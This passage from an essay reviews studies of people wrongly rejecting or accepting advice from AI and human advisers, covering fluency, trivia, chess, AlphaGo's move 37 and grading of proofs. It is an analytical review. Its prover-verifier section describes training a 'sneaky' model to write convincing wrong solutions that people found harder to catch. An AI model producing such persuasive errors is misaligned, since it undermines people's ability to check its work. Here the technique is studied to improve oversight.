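Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) acknowledge that other researchers have not always replicated the accent effect. The effect did not appear in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* (Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues, 2024), which closely repeated a 2021 experiment by Lev-Ari and a colleague, using the same recordings. In the original, British listeners who first heard stories in British accents rated Polish-accented statements 38 out of 100 for truth on average and British-accented ones 60. The gap was smaller, at 44 to 58, among those who first heard the stories in Polish accents. Among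 the 216 listeners in the replication, the averages for both accents were between 53 and 55, whichever accent they had heard the stories in.

Barlow and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with the fluency explanation, because their listeners may have found the Polish accent easy. Those who had heard only British-accented stories wrote down about 50 of 60 key words correctly from Polish-accented sentences, compared with 36 in the original experiment. This is plausible, but the test included no British-accented sentences, so it cannot show that the two accents were equally easy. People can also understand every word and still find listening an effort. If the fluency explanation is right, readers put off by an AI system's odd style should mind it less as they get used to it.

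### A trivia tournament with AI teammates

Unlike these experiments, Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament involved AI. The researchers recorded how AI agents explained their answers and what experienced players did with them. The players formed nine teams and played 24 games, in person and online. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents on models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and players knew them only by nicknames.

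On some questions, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer alone, and teams could mute a teammate they did not trust. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after the start of a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Much of this distrust was therefore justified.

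On other questions, teams answered before and after seeing two AI agents' suggestions, which came with explanations and confidence scores. Across 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. An AI teammate picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Gor and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake:

| | Team was wrong at first and did not adopt a correct AI answer (under-reliance) | Team was right at first and switched to a wrong AI answer (over-reliance) |
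|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| Number of mistakes this implies | About 39 | About 11 |
| Rate when an AI agreed with the team's first answer | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| Rate when no AI agreed with it | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

Each rate should be a share of the decisions in which that mistake was possible. But the two totals add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions, even though a team's first answer cannot be both right and wrong. The 666 decisions used for the over-reliance rate also include many in which neither AI agent was wrong. The two agents gave the same answer in 421 of them, and at least one agreed with the team's correct answer in 604. At least 359 decisions fall in both groups, and in those both agents must have been right. Leaving them out raises the over-reliance rate from 1.7% to at least 3.6%.

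The under-reliance rate is probably also too low. Gor and colleagues' other figures imply that the team was wrong and at least one AI was right in about 553 of the 1,440 decisions (38.4%). If teams missed 39 of those chances, the rate is about 7%. Both mistakes were still uncommon.

Of the 39 missed answers, 20 came from only 31 decisions, in which one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one. Teams kept their wrong answer in 64.5% of these decisions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 79%. Gor and colleagues attribute the high rate to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But one AI supported the team's answer and only one opposed it, and the AI agents' confidence scores were little help in choosing between conflicting answers. Keeping the first answer may therefore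 have been reasonable, in which case it was a false rejection but not under-trust.

Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of each AI explanation, including aspects of its wording that the error rates don't capture. Software calculated 49 of them, such as length, readability and the share of words that also appeared in the question. The AI model GPT-4o rated the other eight, such as coherence. The researchers then tested how well each feature alone could predict whether the AI's answer was correct and which of two explanations the players chose.

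The best predictors of a correct answer were GPT-4o's ratings of how well the explanation reflected an understanding of the question (76% accuracy), its use of evidence (74%) and its coherence (72%). The best predictors of players' choices were more superficial: whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%), how similar its meaning was to the question's (66%) and how many words it shared with the question (63%). These features only weakly predicted a correct answer. Use of evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices.

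The results suggest that players might pass over a correct explanation because it uses its own terms and quotes nothing, but this is uncertain for two reasons. GPT-4o may have rated explanations as more coherent when it judged their answers correct, which would make coherence look like a better guide than it is. Players may also have chosen an explanation because they liked its answer, regardless of its wording. Recordings of the games support this possibility. When teams revised their answers, they relied on agreement between the AI agents about 55% of the time, on their own knowledge about a third of the time, and on the explanations only 4.4% of the time.

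Explanations did sometimes matter. For example, one AI agreed with a team's answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players correctly switched to the second AI's answer because they trusted its quotation from the question more. The quotation was a good way to check the evidence here.

### Tone and displayed reasoning

Experiments that change the text can give better evidence of cause. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI system's moral verdict on it and a chain-of-thought explanation, which set out the reasoning behind the verdict step by step. They left some of the reasoning sound and added one type of flaw to the rest. They also changed the tone of some explanations by adding hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps"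 or confident ones such as "definitely".

| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Average trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing a key step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradicting itself | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Including invented details | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% figure may overstate how often readers wrongly rejected sound reasoning. By design, half of the verdicts went against the answer in the dataset that supplied the situations, so some readers may have reported an error because they reasonably disagreed with the verdict. For missing steps, false acceptance was the larger problem, because about 60% of readers did not notice anything wrong.

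Readers reported errors 50.4% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These averages include cases where the reasoning was sound, so a confident tone may partly have made people less willing to report any error, real or not. But the drop was largest for missing steps, which suggests that a confident tone also made real flaws harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that assertive wording led people to report fewer factual errors in AI answers.

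Park and colleagues found no significant effect of tone on agreement with the verdict or on trust. Average agreement was 3.70 with hedged wording and 3.85 with neutral wording, and average trust was 2.56 and 2.70, respectively. These results give little reason to think that a few cautious words make people reject correct answers.

Showing the reasoning behind advice can make people more willing to accept it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to decide which job candidates to hire, based on ratings of their education and experience. Participants made a decision, saw an AI system's recommendation and then decided again. Some saw no reasoning for the recommendation, some saw one line of reasoning, and others saw three.

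In the first half of the experiment, participants had the same information as the AI, which was designed to be more accurate than they were. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time when it showed no reasoning, 90.0% when it showed brief reasoning and 90.7% when it showed long reasoning. People who saw no reasoning may therefore have slightly under-trusted the AI, although the difference between no reasoning and brief reasoning could be chance.

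In the second half, the experimenters also showed participants a rating of each candidate's personality fit and told them that the AI did not have it. With this rating, participants could be more accurate than the AI, so they should have relied on the AI less. They did, but the reasoning that had reduced possible under-trust in the first half now encouraged over-trust. Agreement with the AI was 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning, compared with 77.3% with none. The rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for participants who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning.

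Chen and colleagues streamlined the model's original reasoning before showing it, much as commercial chatbots do, so they did not test how people react to strange reasoning. The unedited version might have been less persuasive.

### Why fluent AI should mostly cause over-trust

These findings support a serious objection to the idea that people reject correct AI answers because of their wording. Current AI models usually write clear, conventional prose, whether or not the content is true. If people believe what is easy to read, they should trust these models too much. A fluency bias would cause under-trust only when a correct answer is harder to read than people are used to, because it is terse, hedged, dense or oddly phrased.

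This objection is probably right about most everyday chatbot answers. It is weaker when people have to choose between answers. If one answer is correct but awkward and another is wrong but smooth, the same preference for smooth prose causes both a false rejection and a false acceptance. A model's fluent style does not protect every correct answer either, since some need unfamiliar terms or a great deal of detail. The evidence on the four kinds of difficult wording is uneven:

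| Wording | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | Chen and colleagues compared no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning | Agreement was 1 to 4 points lower without reasoning, but about the same for brief and long reasoning |
| Hedged | Park and colleagues added cautious words to AI reasoning | No significant effect on agreement or trust |
| Dense | No direct test here; experiments on print and accents made statements harder to take in | Small effects that often failed to replicate |
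| Oddly phrased | Gor and colleagues compared the features of explanations that players chose | Players favoured explanations that quoted or resembled the question, but wording may not have been the reason |

Researchers have directly tested only hedging in AI text, and only in moral judgements. Terseness has been tested only partially, because the people who saw no reasoning also had less information. The evidence that readers trust dense or oddly phrased answers less comes from analogy and correlation. If they do, the accent experiments suggest that the effect would be largest where the text is hardest to follow, and that warning readers about it might not remove it.

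## Advice that contradicts the judge's own view

A plainly worded answer can still be hard to accept if it contradicts what the reader already thinks. Psychologists study this with judge-advisor experiments, in which a person (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final answer. The main measure is the weight of advice, which Logg and colleagues also used. It is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it completely.

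The blog Overcoming Bias describes a working paper by the psychologist Ilan Yaniv in which people typically give their own opinion a weight of about 70% and an equally qualified adviser's about 30%. Yaniv attributes this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's.

Giving advice too little weight adds little error when the adviser is no better than the judge. If both typically miss the date of an event by 20 years, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the advice is 0.5, which reduces the typical error to about 14 years. A weight of 0.3 reduces it to about 15. But if the adviser typically misses by only 5 years, a weight of 0.3 still leaves an error of about 14 years, while the best weight, 0.94, would bring it just below 5. The added error grows as the adviser becomes more accurate. It also grows with the number of advisers, according to Yaniv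 et al. (2012).

### Advice far from the first estimate

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, confirmed that people favour their own opinions and found that they give advice less weight the further it is from their first estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes two of the experiments, in which people dated historical events and received advice that was near their own estimate, far from it or in between. They gave near advice the most weight and far advice the least. Yaniv also reported that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that taking advice improved accuracy, though by less than it could have. Ren (2021), in *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking*, writes that across earlier studies people used advice steadily less as its distance increased.

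A lower weight does not necessarily mean a smaller change in the estimate. Someone who gives a weight of 0.4 to advice that differs from their estimate by 20 years shifts it by 8 years, while someone who gives a weight of 0.2 to advice that differs by 80 years shifts it by 16.

Giving distant advice less weight can also be reasonable. Suppose a judge who typically misses by 20 years thinks there is a 90% chance that the adviser is equally good and a 10% chance that the adviser is guessing and typically misses by 200 years. If errors follow a bell curve, the best weight is about 0.49 for advice 20 years away and 0.44 for advice 60 years away, but only 0.07 for advice 100 years away. Two people who typically miss by 20 years would rarely differ by 100, so a gap that large suggests that the adviser is guessing. If the judge knew that the adviser was equally good, the best weight would be 0.5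 at any distance. Discounting distant advice is under-trust only when the judge discounts it more than their uncertainty about the adviser justifies.

An answer can also be far from the judge's own estimate without being unfamiliar. If a judge guesses 1850 and the adviser says 1890, the adviser's date is no stranger than the judge's, and another judge might have guessed it. An answer far from everyone's estimate is more like an unfamiliar output. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice* that people discount an extreme opinion when they see a small set of opinions only once.

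### Better advisers at chess tournaments

People discount advice even when they have good reason to think the adviser is better than they are. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025) tested 102 chess players at tournaments in Lebanon. The players judged 20 positions from past games, choosing which side was ahead and whether its lead was small (0.7 pawns) or large (2.4 pawns). After each set of ten, they saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One answer, picked at random, earned $10 if correct.

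Each player received advice from two people. One was an International Master, rated higher than any of the players, who judged 75% of the positions correctly. The other was an unrated casual player who judged 15% correctly, which is worse than guessing. About half of the players knew which adviser they were hearing from, and the rest knew only that the two were equally likely.

| | Weaker half of players | Stronger half of players |
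|---|---|---|
| Correct before the master's advice | 32.9% | 41.2% |
| Correct after it | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Further improvement available | 30.0 points | 22.0 points |
| Kept their answer when they knew the master disagreed | 46.8% | 52.5% |
| Adopted the master's answer in those cases | 39.2% | 42.5% |

The third row compares the players' results with a simple policy of following an adviser who is more accurate than the player. Bouacida and colleagues had not planned this comparison, because they had not expected players to take so little advice.

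Weaker players lost more accuracy by ignoring advice, even though they kept their first answer slightly less often than stronger players did. Both groups gained 9.6 percentage points from the master's advice, but the weaker group started 8.3 points lower, so it finished 8.3 points further below the master's accuracy. The same reluctance to change an answer lowers accuracy more when the first answer is more likely to be wrong.

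Weaker players also moved closer to the master's answer without adopting it in 12.3% of disagreements, compared with 2.5% for stronger players. This was usually a mistake, though moving part of the way is sensible when estimating a date. If a player thinks Black is far ahead and the master thinks White is far ahead, "White is slightly ahead" will usually be wrong whichever of them is right.

These decisions show under-trust more clearly than most of the evidence so far. Players who knew their advice came from the master also knew the master's rating, though not the 75% figure. Even if the master and the players were right every time they agreed, the master must have been right in roughly 60% of their disagreements, yet players adopted the master's answer only about 40% of the time. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players who did not know which adviser they had could tell good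 advice from bad.

Both advisers were human, so distrust of machines cannot explain the result. Bouacida and colleagues say that a comparison with computer advice would have been difficult because chess players have treated computer analysis as the gold standard since the program Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The adviser chose from the same four answers as the player, so the advice was not unfamiliar either. As in Logg and colleagues' airline task, people may have favoured their own judgement.

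### Surprising tips in a virtual kitchen

Advice about a task with many steps is harder to use because people have to work out how to fit it into a plan. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) studied this with a computer game in which 1,011 people ran a kitchen. Lee and Sinchaisri describe the experiment and a smaller follow-up in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*.

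Players had to make four burgers as quickly as possible by assigning the chopping, cooking and plating to workers whose speeds they learned by trial and error. After two rounds with a full staff, the chef, who was the fastest worker, left. Players then had four rounds with only a sous-chef and a server, and most of them saw a tip before each round. One group saw "Server should cook twice", which an algorithm had produced by analysing earlier games. The fastest possible result, 34 units of time, does require the server to cook two of the four burgers, because the sous-chef cannot do everything at once. But the tip looks wrong, because the server takes 12 units to cook a burger and the sous-chef takes only 8. Another group saw "Server should cook once", the tip that earlier players had suggested most often.

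Between 24% and 48% of players followed the algorithm's tip, compared with 83% to 88% for the human tip. But the algorithm's tip was more useful. Of the players who saw it, 19% achieved the fastest possible result in the final round, compared with fewer than 1% in the other groups.

The gap reflects more than the effect of surprise. Many players might have had the server cook once even without a tip, and they would still count as following the human tip. The algorithm's tip was also harder to carry out.

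The follow-up gave 60 new players the algorithm's tip and asked them before each of the last four rounds whether they intended to follow it. Afterwards, 65% agreed that at some point they had not adopted the tip because it was counterintuitive. These players were less likely to say they would follow the tip. The correlation was weak before the first of the four rounds (−0.14) and between −0.31 and −0.34 before the other three. But the correlation with what players actually did was close to zero (−0.13 to 0.06).

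The evidence that people follow a tip less because it is counterintuitive is mixed, and it does not establish how large any effect is. A study of 60 people could easily miss a modest effect. The correlation with intentions may also overstate the role of surprise, since players who had already decided against the tip may have called it counterintuitive to explain their decision.

Rejecting the tip was sometimes reasonable. The tip did not include a schedule, and players who followed it with a poor schedule could do worse than before. One player tried it, took 41 units, dropped it and then took 38 in each remaining round. This player was wrong about the tip, but had seen it fail and could not easily tell whether the tip or the schedule was the cause. Ignoring the tip also did not have to slow players much, because a kitchen in which the server cooked once could in principle finish in 35 units.

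People also sometimes accept advice they first rejected. Another player ignored the tip for two rounds because it seemed counterintuitive, took 38 units each time, then tried it and finished both remaining rounds in 34. In the follow-up, about half of the players who first thought the tip was probably flawed still said it had shown them ideas they would not have had otherwise. An experiment that records only one decision would miss this delayed benefit.

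### Moves that look like a machine's

Surprising content can also make people suspect that it came from a machine. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing tests in chess*, had 24 chess players each play eight fast games and guess after each one whether the opponent was a human or a program. Every opponent took about ten seconds per move, so speed could not give the programs away. There were four opponents, each of which played 48 games in total:

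| Opponent | Games in which players thought it was a program |
|---|---|
| A human amateur | 14 |
| Maia, a program trained to play like a human | 15 |
| Stockfish, a leading chess program, at a low setting | 30 |
| Stockfish at full strength | 36 |

Players often said they had recognised full-strength Stockfish by its precise calculation and its willingness to avoid obvious captures. Its skill was also a clue, because it is far better than any human and almost always reached a winning position, while the human amateur and Maia usually lost. A player who has just been badly beaten may suspect a program without noticing anything odd about its moves.

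The players' expectations also affected how they interpreted mistakes. In *Assessing perceived Humanness of Artificial Intelligence in Chess*, a thesis on the same experiment, Koerts (2024) reports that 23 of the 24 players expected programs to play differently from humans. Some took a simple mistake as a sign of a human, and others as a sign of a weak program.

Players used words such as "strange" and "weird" more often against the weakened Stockfish than against any other opponent, including the full-strength version. At its low setting, Stockfish is programmed to sometimes play an inferior move, and these moves often do not resemble human mistakes. How often players used these words is only a rough measure, partly because games against the full-strength version were shorter and gave players less time to comment. Still, it suggests that a strange-looking move may simply be bad rather than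 too advanced for humans to understand.

Eisma and colleagues measured recognition, not trust, so their experiment cannot show whether players would have rejected advice that looked like a machine's. It does suggest that removing the label from advice may not hide its source, because odd content, like odd wording, can make people suspect a machine.

### Whether the doubts about move 37 were under-trust

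AlphaGo's move 37 was strange mainly because human players would rarely make it. *How Google's AI Viewed the Move No Human Could Understand* reports that AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play the move. AlphaGo had learned to make this estimate from about 30 million moves in games between strong human players, so the estimate doesn't measure how good the move was. AlphaGo chose its moves by estimating which was most likely to win, and it had improved those estimates by playing against itself.

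Some commentators called the move strange or a mistake, and other professionals may have doubted it too. In emeraldemon's *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the day of the game, one amateur passed on an unconfirmed report that the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals had laughed at a move, apparently this one. Another amateur thought that Takemiya, an older Japanese professional, would have approved, because he had played similar moves even further from the edge. The comment about Takemiya suggests that the same move can surprise one expert less than another.

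Opinion began to change within hours. According to Google, Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called it "a beautiful, innovative game". Three days later, the Korean commentator Song Taegon said that players had started to reconsider moves they had thought bad. By 2017, the professional Zhou Ruiyang was saying that no move seemed impossible any more (Google DeepMind, 2017).

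The move's reputation has kept growing. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But Hassabis runs the company that built AlphaGo, and nobody can replay the game without the move to see whether AlphaGo would have lost. KataGo later chose the same move, which is better evidence that it was good, but people watching in 2016 didn't have that evidence.

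Observers had mixed evidence about AlphaGo. It had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and had beaten Lee the day before. But experts had found errors in its games against Fan, and the win against Lee was only one game. The board had 325 empty points, and most moves that strong players would almost never choose are bad. The professionals also could not check the move by working out who was winning. American Go E-Journal reported that they could not tell who was ahead in the middle of the game, when AlphaGo already estimated that it had a high chance of winning.

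Later games in the match also support some caution. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after making a mistake at move 79, in reply to a brilliant move by Lee. Google wrote in its summary that one of AlphaGo's early moves in the fifth game looked like a mistake "but could have been a creative and effective new move". Hassabis called it a bad mistake at the time. Anyone who had concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo's strange moves were always brilliant would have accepted this one too.

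Calling move 37 strange was therefore not under-trust, because the move was rare. Suspecting a mistake was also reasonable for someone with only a few minutes and no better program to consult. Being sure of a mistake is harder to defend, because AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best players, and a professional who could not find a clear refutation had good reason to leave the question open. If Gu Li and the others did laugh the move off, that was probably under-trust, even though they knew more about Go than almost anyone else watching.

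## Correct reasoning by an unusual or unreadable route

The commentators on AlphaGo's move 37 could see the move but had no reasoning to check. A written proof is easier to judge because a grader can check each step. If every step is valid, the proof is correct, however unexpected it is.

Suppose a teacher asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The usual method pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. A pupil might instead imagine 101 people arriving at a party one at a time, each shaking hands with everyone already there. The second person shakes 1 hand, the third shakes 2 and the last shakes 100, so the sum equals the number of handshakes. Each of the 101 people shakes hands with 100 others, and each handshake involves two people, so the total is 101 × 100 ÷ 2 = 5,050. The teacher may never have seen this argument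 but can check it in a minute, so rejecting it would be under-trust.

Another pupil might hand in four pages of tangled working that end in 5,050. If the teacher cannot tell whether the pages prove the answer and so does not accept them as a proof, that may be a false rejection, but it is not clearly under-trust.

We don't yet know whether graders often reject arguments like the handshake one. None of the studies below sorted correct solutions by how unusual they were and compared how often graders rejected them. Their evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that accepting bad reasoning is more common than rejecting good reasoning.

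### Training on correct answers alone

AI reasoning can become hard to follow when training rewards only the final answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using a model from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. The model had already learned from human-written mathematics. In further training, a program rewarded it whenever its final answer matched the known one, whatever its reasoning looked like.

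The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible but still ended in the right answer. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

Kirchner and colleagues asked human contractors to judge solutions from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator, scratch paper or internet access. They were told to judge the whole solution, be lenient about language and guess if they ran out of time.

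Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were noticeably slower and less accurate when judging the trained model's solutions, especially on questions that the model often got wrong. So the solutions had become less legible, at least to people in a hurry.

### What the fall in accuracy leaves out

Less accurate judging does not necessarily mean that contractors rejected more correct solutions. The main experiment collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, and the paper reports their average accuracy and speed without separating false rejections from false acceptances. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so the overall error rate was the average of the two. Many combinations give the same result, as these invented figures show:

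| | False rejections | False acceptances | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable solutions | 20% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Strange solutions, if contractors reject more correct ones | 50% | 20% | 65% | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| Strange solutions, if contractors accept more wrong ones | 20% | 50% | 65% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Strange solutions, if both errors rise equally | 35% | 35% | 65% | 0.77 | 0 |

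In all three cases with strange solutions, contractors are right 65% of the time and have become worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. They lean towards rejecting solutions in only one of the three, so overall accuracy cannot show whether they are biased against correct work.

Kirchner and colleagues excluded contractors who did no better than chance, which could hide a bias toward rejecting solutions. Someone who rejected every solution would be right exactly half of the time, so the exclusion could have removed the most biased people, although it affected only four contractors.

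Solutions also counted as correct if the final answer was right, but contractors had to judge the reasoning too, so a contractor who rejected a right answer because of faulty steps would have counted as mistaken. This may have happened more often with the trained model, since the steps didn't count in its training. Right answers with bad reasoning are common in harder mathematics. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found that requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%.

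The study is good evidence that people can lose the ability to check an AI system's work, but not that they dislike unusual methods. The contractors might have done much better with half an hour per solution.

### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to make the model's solutions easier to check. They used two AI models, a prover that writes solutions and a much smaller verifier that scores how convincing they are. Training went in rounds:

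1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover wrote new solutions in one of two roles. In its "helpful" role, it earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.
3. A fresh verifier trained on a mixture that included these new solutions, and the cycle began again.

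The sneaky solutions give the verifier practice at finding subtle errors. This works only if they look like the helpful ones, because otherwise the verifier can learn to recognise a style instead of a mistake. In the first round, a very small model could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly by the end of training, but in the last round it did little better than chance.

In the ideal result, which real models only approach, the prover's solutions would always be correct and the verifier would always accept them, a property called completeness. The verifier would also reject every wrong solution that a similar prover could write, which is called soundness.

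Over the training rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and stayed coherent, and contractors judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as legible as the starting model's solutions and much more often correct. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small AI verifier also helped human readers.

Training worked well with a verifier about a thousandth the size of the prover. When the verifier was ten times smaller than that, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. Training with a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that were hard to read.

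Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, but this result comes from a weaker pilot study. Ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their judgements.

### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the one trained only for correct answers. The lost accuracy, about 20 percentage points, is the legibility tax.

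Using the checkable model can still be worthwhile, despite its lower accuracy, if people would otherwise reject too many correct answers. Suppose a user accepts 90% of the checkable model's correct solutions. Out of 100 problems, that model solves 60, so the user benefits from 54. The other model solves 80, but if the user accepts only 60% of its correct solutions, they benefit from 48. The more accurate model benefits the user more only if they accept more than 67.5% of its correct solutions. This calculation ignores wrong answers that the user accepts. Including them would probably strengthen the case for the checkable model.

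The 20-point figure may overstate the tax. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. A person who had to solve a hard problem in neat prose, with no rough notes, would probably make more mistakes too. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to read.

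Kim and Lee first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a separate model, the translator, to rewrite each finished solution in a form that a small verifier could check. They rewarded the translator for keeping the solver's answer and for convincing the verifier. Another version of the translator generated arguments for wrong answers to help train the verifier.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9% of the time. A model trained in roughly the way Kirchner and colleagues proposed scored only 22.3%. Translation therefore reduced the accuracy gap with the solver from almost 35 percentage points to 0.1.

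These results are less impressive than they look. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it was bound to keep nearly all of the solver's accuracy, even if its explanations were no easier to follow. Kim and Lee saw the translations become shorter and better organised, but did not test them on people. The comparison with the older method may also be unfair, because that model had no space to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be a main cause of its low score. Both experiments used small models that were already old in 2026.

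Still, translation is a promising remedy when a solution is correct but its working is unreadable. If readers can check that each translated step is valid, they know the answer is right, even if the solver found it another way. But translation does not make an unexpected idea familiar. A clear account of the handshake argument would still surprise a teacher who was looking for pairs of numbers.

### How people grade unfamiliar proofs

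Human graders are sometimes told to reject unfamiliar methods. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues asked 13 judges to mark 5,062 proofs by six AI models as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, or reached the last stages of selection for it. They had to fail any proof that relied on a source or theorem they could not immediately find online. A theorem with a Wikipedia article was acceptable.

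Under this rule, a valid proof that uses a true but obscure theorem counts as incorrect. A judge who marks it that way may be applying the rules correctly, since the models' instructions included a warning that such theorems would earn a zero. But the dataset is not a reliable record of which proofs are valid, because its labels do not separate proofs that cite an obscure theorem from proofs with a real error. The judges' written comments might.

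The rule also protects judges from invented support. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from 2004 in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry, and always when it seemed stuck. A judge who does not recognise a citation from such a model has good reason to doubt it.

Other rules penalized brevity. Judges had to fail a proof that called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious, or that left out long stretches of algebra. Under the guidelines, they had to assume that the model did not know how to fill the gap. Sometimes the model will know, but a judge who sees only the text cannot easily tell.

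Judges could also decline to grade a proof they found too complex or convoluted, so they did not have to guess, as Kirchner and colleagues' contractors did. This option may have removed some of the strangest proofs from the data, including correct ones, so the dataset is poorly suited to finding false rejections of unreadable work.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. But two judges who both distrust an unusual method will agree, so high agreement cannot rule out a shared bias.

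Dekoninck and colleagues report that most of the disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error in the proof and wrongly accepted it.

After the first few hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible problems from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had instructions to flag non-standard theorems even where it thought their use was justified. This could have made the judges more suspicious of unusual proofs, but they agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts about as often after they began seeing the list as before.

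*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of human grades, from 48 experts who graded more than 1,300 AI proofs in university mathematics, in subjects from probability to graph theory. Unlike an obscure-theorem rule, their instructions required full credit for any logically complete proof, including one that took a different route from the reference solution.

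Even so, experts often deducted half to three-quarters of the marks when a model skipped a central step by citing an advanced theorem, or assumed without justification that a graph was finite. The unjustified assumption is a gap, but citing an advanced theorem may be valid. Gonzalez and colleagues discuss the two together, so it is unclear how much credit valid proofs lost. They acknowledge that their grades may undercount valid non-standard proofs.

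Some of these mark deductions probably reflect the purpose of the exercise. A teacher who asks students to prove a result from basic definitions wants to see whether they can do it. Citing a powerful theorem that implies the result doesn't show this, even though the proof is valid. A low mark in that case is weak evidence that the teacher would distrust the proof if a bridge's safety depended on it.

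Human graders also disagree about proofs that contain nothing unusual. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in official solutions to olympiad problems. Two experts each graded 48 of the altered solutions out of 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. So when an AI grader and a single expert disagree about a proof, the expert may be wrong.

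### Novel ideas in peer review

Two large studies of peer review measured how people respond to novelty and found opposite results. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers. Across 2,130 pairs of reviewers and proposals, highly novel proposals received lower scores.

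In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied 20,538 manuscripts sent to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 sent to 47 physics journals. They counted a manuscript as novel if it cited combinations of journals that rarely appear together. The most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. The fifth with the most conventional references were also more likely to be accepted than the fifth with the least conventional, by 16.3 points. The journals seemed to favour new ideas presented alongside familiar ones.

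Both findings may be right. A proposal describes work not yet done, while a manuscript reports results, which can reassure a reviewer about a strange idea. Researchers may also submit a novel manuscript to a leading journal only when its results are strong. Boudreau and colleagues assigned proposals at random, so reviewers could not choose which ones they evaluated, but the novel and conventional proposals may still have differed in quality.

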